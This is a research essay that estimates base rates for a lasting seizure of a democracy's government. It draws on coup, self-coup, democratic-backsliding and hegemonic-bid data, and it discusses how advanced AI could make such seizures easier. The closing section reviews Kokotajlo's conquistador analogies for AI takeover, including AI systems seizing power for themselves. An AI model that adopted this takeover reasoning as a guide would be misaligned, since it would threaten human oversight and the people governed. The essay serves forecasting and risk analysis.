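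After allowing for the dependence between years, the post estimates a range of 0.2% to 1% a year, or 6% to 26% over thirty years. The upper end is hard to accept because, at 1% a year, one would expect about eleven breakdowns in 1,076 country-years, and there were none. Clustering could explain a few missing breakdowns but probably not eleven. At 0.2% a year, one would expect about two, and bad counting or good luck could explain their absence.

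Past income ceilings for democratic failure have not held, either. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Treisman wrote that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 per person. The 2021 draft raised that ceiling to about $26,000, because Hungary had fallen below both Freedom House's and V-Dem's thresholds for democracy in 2018. American income was still about twice as high, at $55,000.

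### Leaders who seize power from within

Coup counts based on Powell and Thyne's definition exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader makes a sudden illegal move to remove the limits on their own power. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) compared eight existing data sets, found that they disagreed considerably, and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022.

The political scientists John Chin and Joseph Wright maintain another list as part of the Colpus data set. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the data set, which records who carried out each coup and what they wanted. In an article republished by Asia Times, Chin and Wright count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. A third of the 46 took place in the past decade.

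Including self-coups raises the estimates. If four in five of Goldsmith's 147 cases succeeded, adding them to Powell and Thyne's 245 successes would raise the all-states figure from 46% to about 60%. But many of those leaders were already dictators, so Chin and Wright's 46 cases fit the thirty-year question better. About 37 of them succeeded, in perhaps 5,000 country-years of democracy since 1945. That gives 0.7% a year, or 20% over thirty years, for a democracy of average wealth and age. Chin and Wright say self-coups are rare in long-established democracies, so the American figure should be well below 20%.

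### How a few disputed cases change the estimate

One new case can double the estimate for a class with no events, and several recent cases could count as events among rich democracies. Democracies above the Argentine threshold had accumulated 736 country-years by 1990, and about 35 such countries have added over 1,000 since. If the total is rounded to 2,000, Laplace's rule gives a given country a 1.5% chance of an event within thirty years if none has happened so far, 3% if one has, and 4.4% if two have.

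Thailand is the only case where soldiers succeeded. The army took power in 2006 and again in 2014. Both were clearly coups, but whether Thailand was a rich democracy depends on the measure. By 2006 its income had probably reached Argentina's 1975 level, but it was far below Treisman's $26,000. Polity still rated the country a democracy before the 2006 coup, whereas Freedom House had already downgraded it to "partly free". Both coups also came after a court had annulled an election. A forecaster who uses Polity and the 1975 income line would add two events, and one who uses Freedom House or the higher income line would add none.

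The Thai seizures also may not count as lasting. The 2006 junta held an election after fifteen months. The leader of the 2014 coup ruled for four years and ten months before holding one, which would fall just short of a five-year test.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours. Chin and Wright count the episode as a failed self-coup, though it falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup.

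They also count Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 US election by pressuring local officials and his vice-president. The Cline Center classes the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup, but Powell and Thyne's rules exclude it because the crowd came from outside the state and Trump was still president. Polity coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman leaves that coding out, arguing that it breaks Polity's own criteria. Including it would add a breakdown in the world's richest large democracy and raise the estimate from 1.5% to 3%.

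Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro in 2025 of plotting to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. Powell and Thyne leave out coups that come to light only in a later trial. On 8 January 2023, a week after his successor took office, rioters stormed the government buildings in Brasília, but most of them were civilians. The Cline Center's broader definition can include both the conspiracy and the riot. Brazil is a middle-income country, so it belongs among the rich democracies only if the income threshold is low.

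The attempts in South Korea, the United States and Brazil all failed, and it isn't obvious how failed attempts should affect an estimate of successful ones. Three attempts in 2,000 country-years imply a rate of about 0.2% a year by Laplace's rule. If four in five attempts would normally succeed, as in Chin and Wright's data, the thirty-year chance of a successful self-coup is 4.7%. If the success rate is instead estimated from these three cases alone, Laplace's rule gives one in five, and the chance falls to 1.2%. Some readers will take three attempts within about four years as a warning, while others will be reassured that all three failed in rich or fairly rich democracies.

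### The range, and what coups leave out

For the thirty-year question, the estimate from coups in all states is about 20% to 68%, depending on the list of coups and the period. The estimate from rich democracies is about 0.5% to 6%, though 10% can't be ruled out statistically. The lower range deserves more weight because income and long experience of democracy predict democratic survival in nearly every data set. Within that range, about 1% to 5% seems reasonable, before any reduction for seizures that don't last.

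The range describes the risk without advanced AI, so a forecaster who expects AI to make seizures easier has reason to estimate a higher risk. The range also leaves out seizures by companies.

Coup data also miss the most recent failures of fairly rich democracies. The highest-income breakdowns in Treisman's data are Hungary in 2018 and Poland in 2016, though Poland counts only under V-Dem's stricter standard of liberal democracy. In both countries, elected governments weakened the checks on their own power without using the army. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* reported after a 2023 talk by Treisman that he considered a breakdown in the United States very unlikely but a decline in the quality of its democracy quite plausible.

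## Estimating from elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with just over half of the vote. This majority allowed Fidesz to rewrite the constitution, and it then changed the courts, the media regulator and the election law by ordinary legal steps. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this process executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one after another until the opposition can no longer challenge the leader effectively. Bermeo found that open coups, self-coups and election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement had become more common.

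Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power are the candidate class closest to the route in which a sitting leader uses AI to escape every check. V-Dem, whose ratings Treisman also used, dates its cases by fixed rules.

### Turning a slow decline into a countable event

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index scores each country from 0 to 1 every year on its elections, voting rights, and freedoms of expression and association. The Episodes of Regime Transformation data set uses this index to find periods of sustained decline. According to the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), an episode may begin in any year when the score falls by at least 0.01, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when five years pass without another fall of 0.01, or when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 more gradually.

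A democracy in an episode has broken down if it stops holding multiparty elections for its government or becomes an "electoral autocracy", where such elections continue but are no longer free and fair. The second case counts as a breakdown only if the country then holds one election under the new conditions or stays an autocracy for five years.

Under these rules, researchers record an episode only after the score has fallen by 0.10, and then backdate its start. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) added Croatia to the list of declining countries this year and traced its decline back to 2012. A decline that courts or voters stop at 0.08 never enters the data, so the recorded episodes look more likely to end in democratic breakdown than declines in general.

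The breakdown rate also depends partly on how many episodes began in weak democracies. V-Dem classes a country as a democracy only if its score is above 0.5, so a loss of 0.10 takes a country that starts at 0.58 below the threshold but leaves one that starts at 0.88 far above it.

### Hungary and Venezuela

Hungary's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties and checks by courts and parliament to the electoral index, fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025. Nord and colleagues report no larger fall in any country still in decline. About half of the fall came in the first four or five years. V-Dem still classed Hungary as a democracy until 2018, so a forecaster looking at the data in 2017 would have seen a long decline but no breakdown.

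One could reasonably date Orbán's seizure of power to 2010, when the decline began, or to 2018, when democracy broke down. Using the 2018 date, it would not pass a five-year test of persistence until 2023. It's also debatable whether his control was ever unchecked. Opposition parties kept contesting elections on unfair terms, and when V-Dem's scores end, they were organising for the April 2026 election.

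Venezuela went further than Hungary. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and had a new constitution within a year. His allies in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court in 2004 and filled the new seats, and a referendum in 2009 abolished presidential term limits. When Chávez died in 2013, his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, took over and became more repressive. By 2025 Venezuela had one of the world's lowest scores for liberal democracy, though V-Dem still classed it as an electoral autocracy, the same category as Hungary. Each country counts as one breakdown, although only Venezuela clearly resembles a lasting seizure of power.

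### From the first decline to a lasting breakdown

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) distinguish democracies that survive by avoiding an episode of decline from those that go through one without breaking down. From 1900 to 2019, they counted 96 episodes that began in democracies, over 4,374 country-years in which a democracy was not already in decline. Since 1993 there have been 59 episodes in 2,188 country-years, or 2.7% a year. At that rate, a democracy has a 56% chance of entering an episode within thirty years.

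The rate of new episodes per country-year rose from 1.7% before 1993 to 2.7% since then. Boese and colleagues report a nearly sixfold increase in the number of new episodes a year, from 0.4 to 2.27, but most of that increase occurred because there were more democracies that could decline.

For the second stage, Boese and colleagues found that 65 of the 84 completed episodes (77%) ended in breakdown, and the share since 1993 is the same. *U-turns* (2025), a V-Dem Institute policy brief, reports 41 breakdowns among the 49 episodes from 1994 to 2023 whose outcome is known, or 84%.

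Both figures are probably too high, because researchers can record a breakdown at the next unfair election but may need five years without further decline to confirm a survival. Unresolved episodes are therefore more likely than resolved ones to end in survival. If all twelve episodes that Boese and colleagues left open had ended that way, the share of episodes since 1993 that ended in breakdown would be 61%.

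Two other published figures are lower, but they measure different things. Nord and colleagues report that 28 of the 44 countries now in decline started as democracies and that 15 of those, or 54%, have already broken down. That list leaves out countries that have recovered, such as Brazil and Poland, and includes several whose decline has only just begun. Our World in Data (2026) reports that 32% of all episodes change a country from democracy to autocracy or the reverse. Its 680 episodes include dictatorships becoming harsher and democracies improving, most of which could never have produced such a change.

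Multiplying the recent onset rate of 2.7% by 77% gives a breakdown hazard of 2.1% a year, or 47% over thirty years. The thirty-year figure is slightly too high, because an episode that begins near the end of the period may not finish within it. Boese and colleagues found that episodes lasted a little under five years on average.

The last stage is persistence. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studied "democratic turnarounds", now called U-turns by V-Dem, in which recovery closely follows democratic decline. According to the V-Dem Institute, 54% of the breakdowns since 1994 ended in a U-turn, usually within about five years of the first decline. Recovery almost never happens after ten years, and Bolivia is the only possible exception. If 46% of breakdowns last, the hazard of a lasting breakdown is just under 1% a year, or 25% over thirty years.

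Even that figure depends on how long a recovery must last to count. Zambia returned to democracy by 2022 and counts as a successful U-turn, but by 2025 V-Dem classed it as an autocracy again.

### How different are rich democracies?

The average democracy since 1993 has been poorer and younger than the United States. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao (2022) argued in *Why Democracies Survive* that the erosion of democratic norms seldom ends in collapse and that, with rare exceptions, affluent democracies will endure. Their argument is compatible with the 77% breakdown rate if rich democracies seldom enter an episode.

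The regressions by Boese and colleagues point in that direction. Higher income is associated with fewer episodes, although the link is only marginally significant in one of their two models. They find no link between income and survival once an episode has begun, and conclude that development then has "zero influence". Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the estimated effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.32, which is compatible with a substantial protective effect or a harmful one. The estimate rests on 352 country-years of decline, few of them in rich countries. Almost nothing is therefore known about how well rich democracies survive an episode.

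The 22 countries that V-Dem groups as Western Europe and North America are a closer comparison. At least five episodes have begun there since 1993, over about 700 country-years: two in the United States, starting in 2016 and 2024, and one each in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. That is 0.7% per country per year, about a quarter of the rate for all democracies.

Only the first American episode has ended, and the country stayed a democracy. With no breakdowns in one completed case, Laplace's rule gives a breakdown share of one third. The table uses that share for the lower Western figures and the general 77% for the higher ones. It assumes that in both groups, 46% of breakdowns last.

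| Chance over 30 years | All democracies, rates since 1993 | Western Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|
| An episode begins | 56% | 19% |
| Democracy breaks down | 47% | 7–15% |
| The breakdown lasts | 25% | 3–7% |

No country in the Western group has had a democratic breakdown since 1993. Applying Laplace's rule directly to 700 country-years without a breakdown gives a 4% chance of one over thirty years, or about 2% for a lasting breakdown. The staged estimate is higher because it treats the four unresolved episodes as signs of increased risk, while the direct estimate counts them only as cases where no breakdown has occurred. Treisman's model of American breakdown risk gives about 2% with V-Dem data, which is closer to the direct estimate, but he fitted it before any of these four episodes began.

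### The United States as a current case

For the thirty-year question, the first stage may no longer be uncertain, because Nord and colleagues code the United States as having been in an episode since 2024. Its Liberal Democracy Index score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in one year. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall, five after military coups and one after a self-coup in Tunisia. V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than fifty years as a liberal one.

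A forecaster who accepts this coding and applies the average rates gets a 77% chance of breakdown and a 35% chance of lasting breakdown. Using the Western breakdown share of one third instead lowers the chance of lasting breakdown to 15%. Both estimates of lasting breakdown are well above the 3–7% in the table, which is for a Western democracy that is not in decline when the thirty years begin.

There are good reasons to expect the United States to do better than the average country in an episode. Boese and colleagues found that strong judicial constraints on the executive and long experience of democracy were both associated with democracy surviving, whereas legislative constraints made no detectable difference. In 2025, the American score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the steepest fall of any component, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to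 0.84. If the statistical pattern holds, the legislative check, which has weakened most, matters less at this stage than the judicial one. But the judicial score is at its lowest since 1900, and Nord and colleagues describe officials refusing to follow court orders.

V-Dem updates its election scores only in election years, so the American figures for 2025 still reflect the free and fair election of 2024. For that reason, Nord and colleagues described the 2026 midterm elections as decisive in March of that year. An American president whose party loses Congress can't do what Orbán did with the two-thirds majority he held from his first year in power. Timing also matters because the V-Dem Institute found that successful recoveries usually begin within one electoral cycle, and the American episode began only in 2024.

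Democracies have often survived such leaders because the leaders made mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) paired democracies that survived such a leader with similar ones that did not. The leaders in both groups attacked the media, civil society and the courts in much the same way, but those in the surviving democracies made serious policy blunders or miscalculations that cost them office. Opponents can make mistakes too. The V-Dem Institute cites *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* (Cleary and Öztürk, 2022) for the finding that breakdown is most likely when opponents try to remove the leader by irregular means. Past survival rates might therefore not hold for leaders who get better advice, including from AI.

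### Do expert scores exaggerate the decline?

All these rates rely on the judgement of the experts who score countries for V-Dem. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for the same trend in more objective evidence, such as how often incumbents lose elections, how large their winning margins are, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are killed or jailed. On average across the world, they found little sign of decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation is that the experts have become more pessimistic after years of news about democratic crisis, and now give lower scores to conduct they would once have overlooked.

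Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, most of them V-Dem researchers, replied the same year in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that the objective indicators cover only part of democracy and also require judgement. They tested V-Dem's data for growing pessimism among its experts and found little evidence of it.

Their first point is strong for executive aggrandizement. A leader who controls the broadcasters and redraws the electoral districts can win by an ordinary margin without jailing any journalists, and few of Little and Meng's indicators would detect this. But their argument concerns the world average, which, as they recognise, can stay flat while particular countries decline severely. V-Dem's tests are reassuring, though its researchers are checking their own data.

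Agreement among the main rating organisations doesn't resolve the dispute. The Pew Research Center describes how V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit rate American democracy. The first two rely on experts, who could make the same error if they read the same news. Such an error would be hard to detect, as the first part of the American decline shows. The score fell by 0.04 in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Nord and colleagues link that fall to his threats against the press during the campaign, but a sceptic could read it as experts marking the country down for what they expected to happen next.

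Little and Meng's objection affects the onset rate most. If the whole increase since 1993 is an illusion and the true rate is still the 1.7% a year of 1900 to 1992, the thirty-year chance of a lasting breakdown for all democracies falls from 25% to 16%. That is still much higher than the figure for coups in rich democracies. The objection matters more for the United States, where the estimate depends on whether a single recent episode is real and how serious it is. But even someone who doubts the world average would need a separate argument to dismiss the US fall of 0.22 in two years, particularly when much of it reflects public acts such as the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies.

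### How much of the gap comes from partial declines

The estimate from coups in rich democracies was about 1% to 5%, with a midpoint of 3%, before any reduction for seizures that don't last. Counting every V-Dem episode as a seizure would put the risk for a Western democracy at 19%, which is 16 percentage points above the midpoint of the coup estimate. If only breakdowns count, the midpoint is 11% and the gap shrinks to 8 points. About half of the 16-point gap therefore comes from counting partial declines, such as Greece's, as seizures.

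Requiring the breakdown to last lowers the midpoint to about 5%. If about half of coups last, the coup figure falls to 1.5%. The remaining difference of three or four points roughly measures the risk of leaders dismantling democracy from office, which coup data omit. It can't simply be added to the coup estimate, because V-Dem's episodes include declines caused by coups, as in Mali and Niger. None of the five Western episodes involved a military coup, so the overlap is small for rich countries but substantial for the world as a whole.

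Some of the remaining cases are still not seizures in the full sense. Of the ten countries with the largest declines that did not follow a recent democratic opening, nine began as democracies, including Hungary, Serbia, India and Mexico, where democracy has since broken down. All four still held multiparty elections in 2025. Their governments had tilted electoral competition in their own favour, but a forecaster who requires unchecked control might count none of them. Venezuela and Nicaragua would qualify under almost any definition.

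This class supports an estimate of about 2% to 15% for a lasting breakdown of American democracy within thirty years, before any effect of AI. The lower figure comes from treating the United States as an ordinary Western democracy, and the upper figure from treating it as already in an episode. The 35% estimate from worldwide averages deserves little weight because most of the countries in those averages had weaker courts and far less experience of democracy. If only half of lasting breakdowns give the leader unchecked control, the estimate for that outcome is about 1% to 8%.

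## Estimating from states' bids to dominate their rivals

A group that seized the government of the leading AI power might go on to control other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how, if AI rapidly improves AI, the first project to build a system with human-level abilities could soon have such a large advantage that it becomes, in effect, a world government. Someone worried about that outcome may want to start their estimate from hegemonic bids, which are attempts by one state to dominate its system. States belong to the same system when each has to take the others' behaviour into account.

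### Europe's five failed bids

Historians usually count five bids to dominate Europe since about 1500. The Habsburgs, who ruled Spain, Austria and much of Italy and the Low Countries, had lost their chance of supremacy by 1648, after more than a century of wars. Louis XIV of France fought successive alliances led by England, the Dutch Republic and Austria, and made peace in 1713–14 without gaining the dominance he sought. Napoleon controlled most of the continent by 1810 but lost it all by 1815. Germany made the fourth and fifth bids in the two world wars and lost both.

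The usual explanation for these failures is balancing. When one state threatens to dominate, the others build up their own forces (internal balancing) or form alliances against it (external balancing). A weaker state can also join the stronger side (bandwagoning). The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

Even in Europe, balancing was slow and unreliable. Austria, Prussia and Russia each allied with Napoleon at some point, and the four other great powers did not all fight him at once until 1813. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that states often formed coalitions against would-be hegemons within Europe, but did so much less often against the leading sea power. In the global maritime system, greater concentrations of power led to fewer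 and smaller opposing coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

A state that leads in AI could resemble either kind of power. While it sells access to its models, other countries have reasons to stay on good terms with it. They would have strong reasons to combine against it if they expected it to disarm them, but by then they might be too weak. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi (2011) divides a state's rise into three stages. At first, more power makes the state safer, because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Further growth frightens other states into balancing against it, which makes it less safe. If it grows so strong that no coalition could defeat it, the others give up balancing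 and bandwagon with it.

AI might take a state through the middle stage unusually fast. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) points out that the top AI companies are only a few months apart, but that a lead of this length would mean a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Her argument is about companies, but it applies equally to the states that control them.

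### Domination outside Europe

Waltz's claim covers all of history, but most of the evidence for it came from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested it on eight case studies from other places and periods, spanning about 2,800 years. Two of the studies concern Rome, so the eight cover seven systems. The other six systems are the Middle East under Assyria; Greece and Persia; ancient India; ancient China; the Americas from 1400 to 1800; and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and his co-editors conclude that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

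Assyria came to dominate the Middle East in the seventh century BC, and Rome the Mediterranean in the second. In India, the kingdom of Magadha grew into the Maurya empire, which ruled most of the subcontinent. The state of Qin conquered its last Chinese rival in 221 BC. Persia is the clearest failure, since the Greeks defeated its invasions in the fifth century BC. In early modern East Asia, China was already far stronger than its neighbours, and Korea and Vietnam accepted its superior rank.

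*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman et al., 2008) argues, according to a blog summary, that balancing has played a role only about half of the time. That is not the failure rate of bids, because states can balance and still lose. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books on the subject, concludes that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations.

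Balancing often fails because each state would rather leave it to others. States may also disagree about which power is the real threat, and an alliance against one rising power can help another to rise. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, adds that the state seeking domination can exploit these weaknesses. It can split its opponents by offering some of them gains, deceive or terrorise them, and reform its own army, taxes and administration to get more out of each conquest. Such reforms also help it overcome a second obstacle, which is that expansion usually takes more resources the further an army goes from home.

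Alliances against the strongest state may only postpone its domination. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024) examines three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China, that each had three great powers. It finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. Yet each system eventually came to be dominated by a single state. Rome overpowered the Mediterranean kingdoms, and both Chinese systems ended in unification.

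The estimate also depends on the length of the record. Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. If the Chinese record had also stopped after 320 years, in 336 BC, it would have ended with several strong states still competing and no sign that balancing had failed for good. But Europe has now gone more than 500 years without a single master, longer than the whole Chinese period, so the choice of end date can't explain all the difference.

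### Success per bid

None of Europe's five bids for dominance succeeded. Laplace's rule gives the next bid a 14% chance of success, and the 95% upper bound on that chance is 45%. If American predominance after 1991 counts as a sixth bid and a success, Laplace's rule gives 25%. Counting it is doubtful, because the United States gained its position when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it never controlled Russian or Chinese policy.

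Kaufman and his co-editors judge whole systems, so a success rate per bid requires a separate count. Assyria, Rome, the Mauryas and Qin succeeded, while Persia's attempt on Greece failed, which gives an ancient success rate of four in five. This count leaves out early modern East Asia, where China was already dominant, and the Americas, where several separate systems make bids hard to count. Using the ancient record instead of the European one changes how a new bid looks, from close to hopeless to likely to succeed.

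Much of this contrast arises because the European list includes every major bid, while the ancient list mostly includes the bid that ended the competition. In China, Wei and Qi each tried to dominate before Qin did, and their rivals defeated both. If two failed bids came before each of the four ancient successes, the success rate falls from 80% to 4 in 13, or 31%. Five failures in a row would happen about once in 3,000 times at the 80% rate but about 16% of the time at the 31% rate, so Europe's record could be partly luck.

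Pooling the five European bids with the five ancient ones gives a success rate of 40%, and adding the eight assumed failures lowers it to 22%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth but may still be too high. Historians rarely call something a hegemonic bid unless the state came close enough to success to alarm its neighbours, so the list leaves out attempts that failed early.

### From a bid to control of a government

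To answer the thirty-year question, a forecaster first needs to know how many bids to expect. Five in about 500 years is 1% a year, which gives a 26% chance of at least one in thirty years. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 27% if the forecaster counts only the 81 years since 1945 and sees no bid in them. Both figures may be too high for ordinary conquest. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, calls the prospect of a new hegemon in Eurasia remote.

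The forecaster also has to decide whether the seizure of a government comes before the bid or after it. Napoleon took power in a coup in 1799, and Hitler had been a dictator for five years when he started the Second World War. Yang Jian seized the throne of northern China in 581 and conquered the south eight years later. In cases like these, the group already controls its own state when the bid begins, and the bid only determines how much further its power extends. The estimates from coups and elected leaders already cover such seizures, so including them here would count them twice.

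A company making such a bid would also have to contend with its own state first. Forethought considers a private company the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can take it over. But Cotra thinks a company could plausibly produce weapons that threaten the American military.

The order was reversed in Rome, which dominated the Mediterranean by about 188 BC before its generals used armies built up through conquest to overthrow the republic. But almost 140 years passed before Julius Caesar marched on Rome, so a similar case would fall outside the question's thirty-year window unless AI made the overthrow come much sooner.

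Two possibilities remain to be estimated from this class. A foreign ruler could conquer the leading democracy, or the democracy could dominate its rivals and its leaders could then use their new power at home. Suppose that each kind of bid is equally likely and that any successful bid would rely on advanced AI. A successful foreign ruler might take over the democracy's government half of the time. In the other half, he might control only its foreign policy, which is all that Kaufman and his co-editors require for hegemony. If the democracy wins, its leaders might seize lasting control at home a quarter of the time. On average, 37.5% of successful bids would then satisfy the question. These shares are guesses, and no data set gives better ones.

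| Record used | Successes / bids | Chance that a bid succeeds | Thirty-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe since about 1500 | 0 / 5 | 14% by Laplace's rule | 1.4% |
| Europe and the ancient cases, with assumed earlier failures | 4 / 18 | 22% | 2.2% |
| Europe and the ancient cases, without them | 4 / 10 | 40% | 3.9% |
| Ancient cases only | 4 / 5 | 80% | 7.8% |

Each figure in the last column is the 26% chance of a bid multiplied by the bid's chance of success and by 37.5%. The result varies more than fivefold with the choice of region and era, but it stays below 10% because most thirty-year periods contain no bid.

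### Nuclear weapons

All of the bids in the table began before nuclear weapons existed. A nuclear-armed state that is losing a conventional war can now destroy the attacker's cities, provided that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. The attacker could therefore lose far more than it gained, even if it won every battle. The defending state doesn't need allies to make this threat, so it matters much less if other states leave the balancing to someone else.

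The record since 1945 fits this argument. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, reports an average of one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries, but arguably none since the Second World War. At that average rate, 81 years without such a war would be extremely unlikely. But these wars were becoming less frequent long before 1945, and Levy counts only three in the twentieth century. At three per century, there is about a 9% chance of an 81-year gap even without nuclear weapons. Deterrence is a good explanation of the long peace, though probably not the only one. Even during its four years as the sole nuclear power, the United States did not try to conquer its rivals.

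AI might weaken deterrence. Forethought suggests that a project with superintelligent AI might "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers", though it calls this speculative. Doing so would mean finding nearly every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or disabling the systems that command them. If a rival had 300 warheads ready to launch, even an attacker that stopped 99% of them would let three through.

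Rivals would also have time to react if they saw the danger coming. To gain access to the leading models, they could threaten war or cut off parts needed to make chips, and Forethought warns that they might steal the models or launch strikes. These are all forms of balancing, which is more likely to work while the leader's advantage is still small. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten.

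If there is a one-in-four chance that AI makes nuclear disarmament by force possible within thirty years, and bids otherwise fail, the figures in the table fall to between 0.3% and 2%. This assumes that the number of bids doesn't depend on their chances of success, which is probably wrong, because governments that thought they could disarm their rivals safely would be more tempted to try. If the chance of a bid in that situation were 80% instead of 26%, the range would be about 1% to 6%. The lower half of that range seems more reasonable, since the upper end relies on the ancient record without its failed bids.

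This reduction applies only to one state conquering another. Nuclear weapons do not stop a president, a general or a company head from seizing power at home, and anyone who did so in the United States would control its nuclear arsenal.

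## Estimating from small forces that conquered large societies

A state that tries to dominate its rivals usually starts with one of the largest armies in its system. A general or the head of an AI company who tried to seize the American government would start with far fewer followers than the government has. Someone who thinks AI could make up for this difference will look for small groups that have defeated large societies, and the usual examples come from the Spanish and Portuguese expansion of the early 1500s. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which AI Impacts published in 2020.

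### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city and inflicted heavy losses. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and defeated an Aztec army of 80,000 to 300,000.

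Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in 1532. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. Pizarro claimed to come in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and captured him. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him, then took the capital with the help of local forces. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

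Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers, good ships, and more support from home than the other two. Between 1506 and 1513 he captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, though he found allies in local conflicts. Kokotajlo credits him with completing his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year and so never closed the Red Sea to rival traders.

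Kokotajlo infers that a modest lead in technology, combined with skill in strategy and diplomacy, is occasionally enough for a small force to conquer a much larger society. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico, so he thinks equipment can't fully explain the conquest. He attributes the difference in skill mainly to experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for more than a century. Pizarro consulted Cortés before he set out, whereas the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

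In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror wins a small victory, gains allies from it and uses them in the next battle, while more and more people obey him because they expect others to. Kokotajlo was arguing against people who thought an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He was mostly concerned with AI systems seizing power for themselves, but he also imagined a human faction with AI advisers defeating one without them. That scenario is close to the thirty-year question as long as the humans stay in charge of their advisers.

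### Was it disease, or a larger lead?

In the longest reply to the AI Impacts post, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed huge numbers of Native Americans, who had no immunity. Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and Barnett pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

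Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that the survivors of an epidemic that killed 90% of a population would still outnumber the Spaniards by about 1,000 to one, down from 10,000 to one. Barnett replied that a society with such losses may also lose its chain of command, which would reduce its power by much more than 90%. Neither had a good way to measure this effect. Kokotajlo later suggested that the death toll by the time of the conquests was closer to 50%, comparable to the Black Death in Europe. He predicted, without having checked, that small bands of outsiders had not taken over European kingdoms after the Black Death.

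The timing of the epidemics favours Kokotajlo's view in Mexico and Barnett's in Peru. Cortés was already ruling through Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed Cortés's allies too. In Peru, an epidemic killed the previous emperor and his heir around 1526, and Pizarro exploited the division created by the war over the succession.

Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. Before finishing the first, a nineteenth-century narrative, he published his predictions in *predictions questions about conquistadors* (2020). He was 80% confident that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. He later scored this prediction as correct and thought the chance might even have been above 50%. Writing predictions down first is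 good practice, but this one was about his own future opinion, and he judged it himself.

Another commenter objected that the Spanish lead was not modest, quoting a military historian who put Native American armies "thousands of years behind their Old World agrarian counterparts" in military technology. The historian thought that horses, steel, disciplined formations or disease would each probably have been enough alone, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. Kokotajlo saw no strong conflict with his own account, since he also considered technology the main factor. But the size of the lead matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a group plotting a seizure with AI is more likely to have a small advantage over everyone else than one as large as that of steel weapons over obsidian ones.

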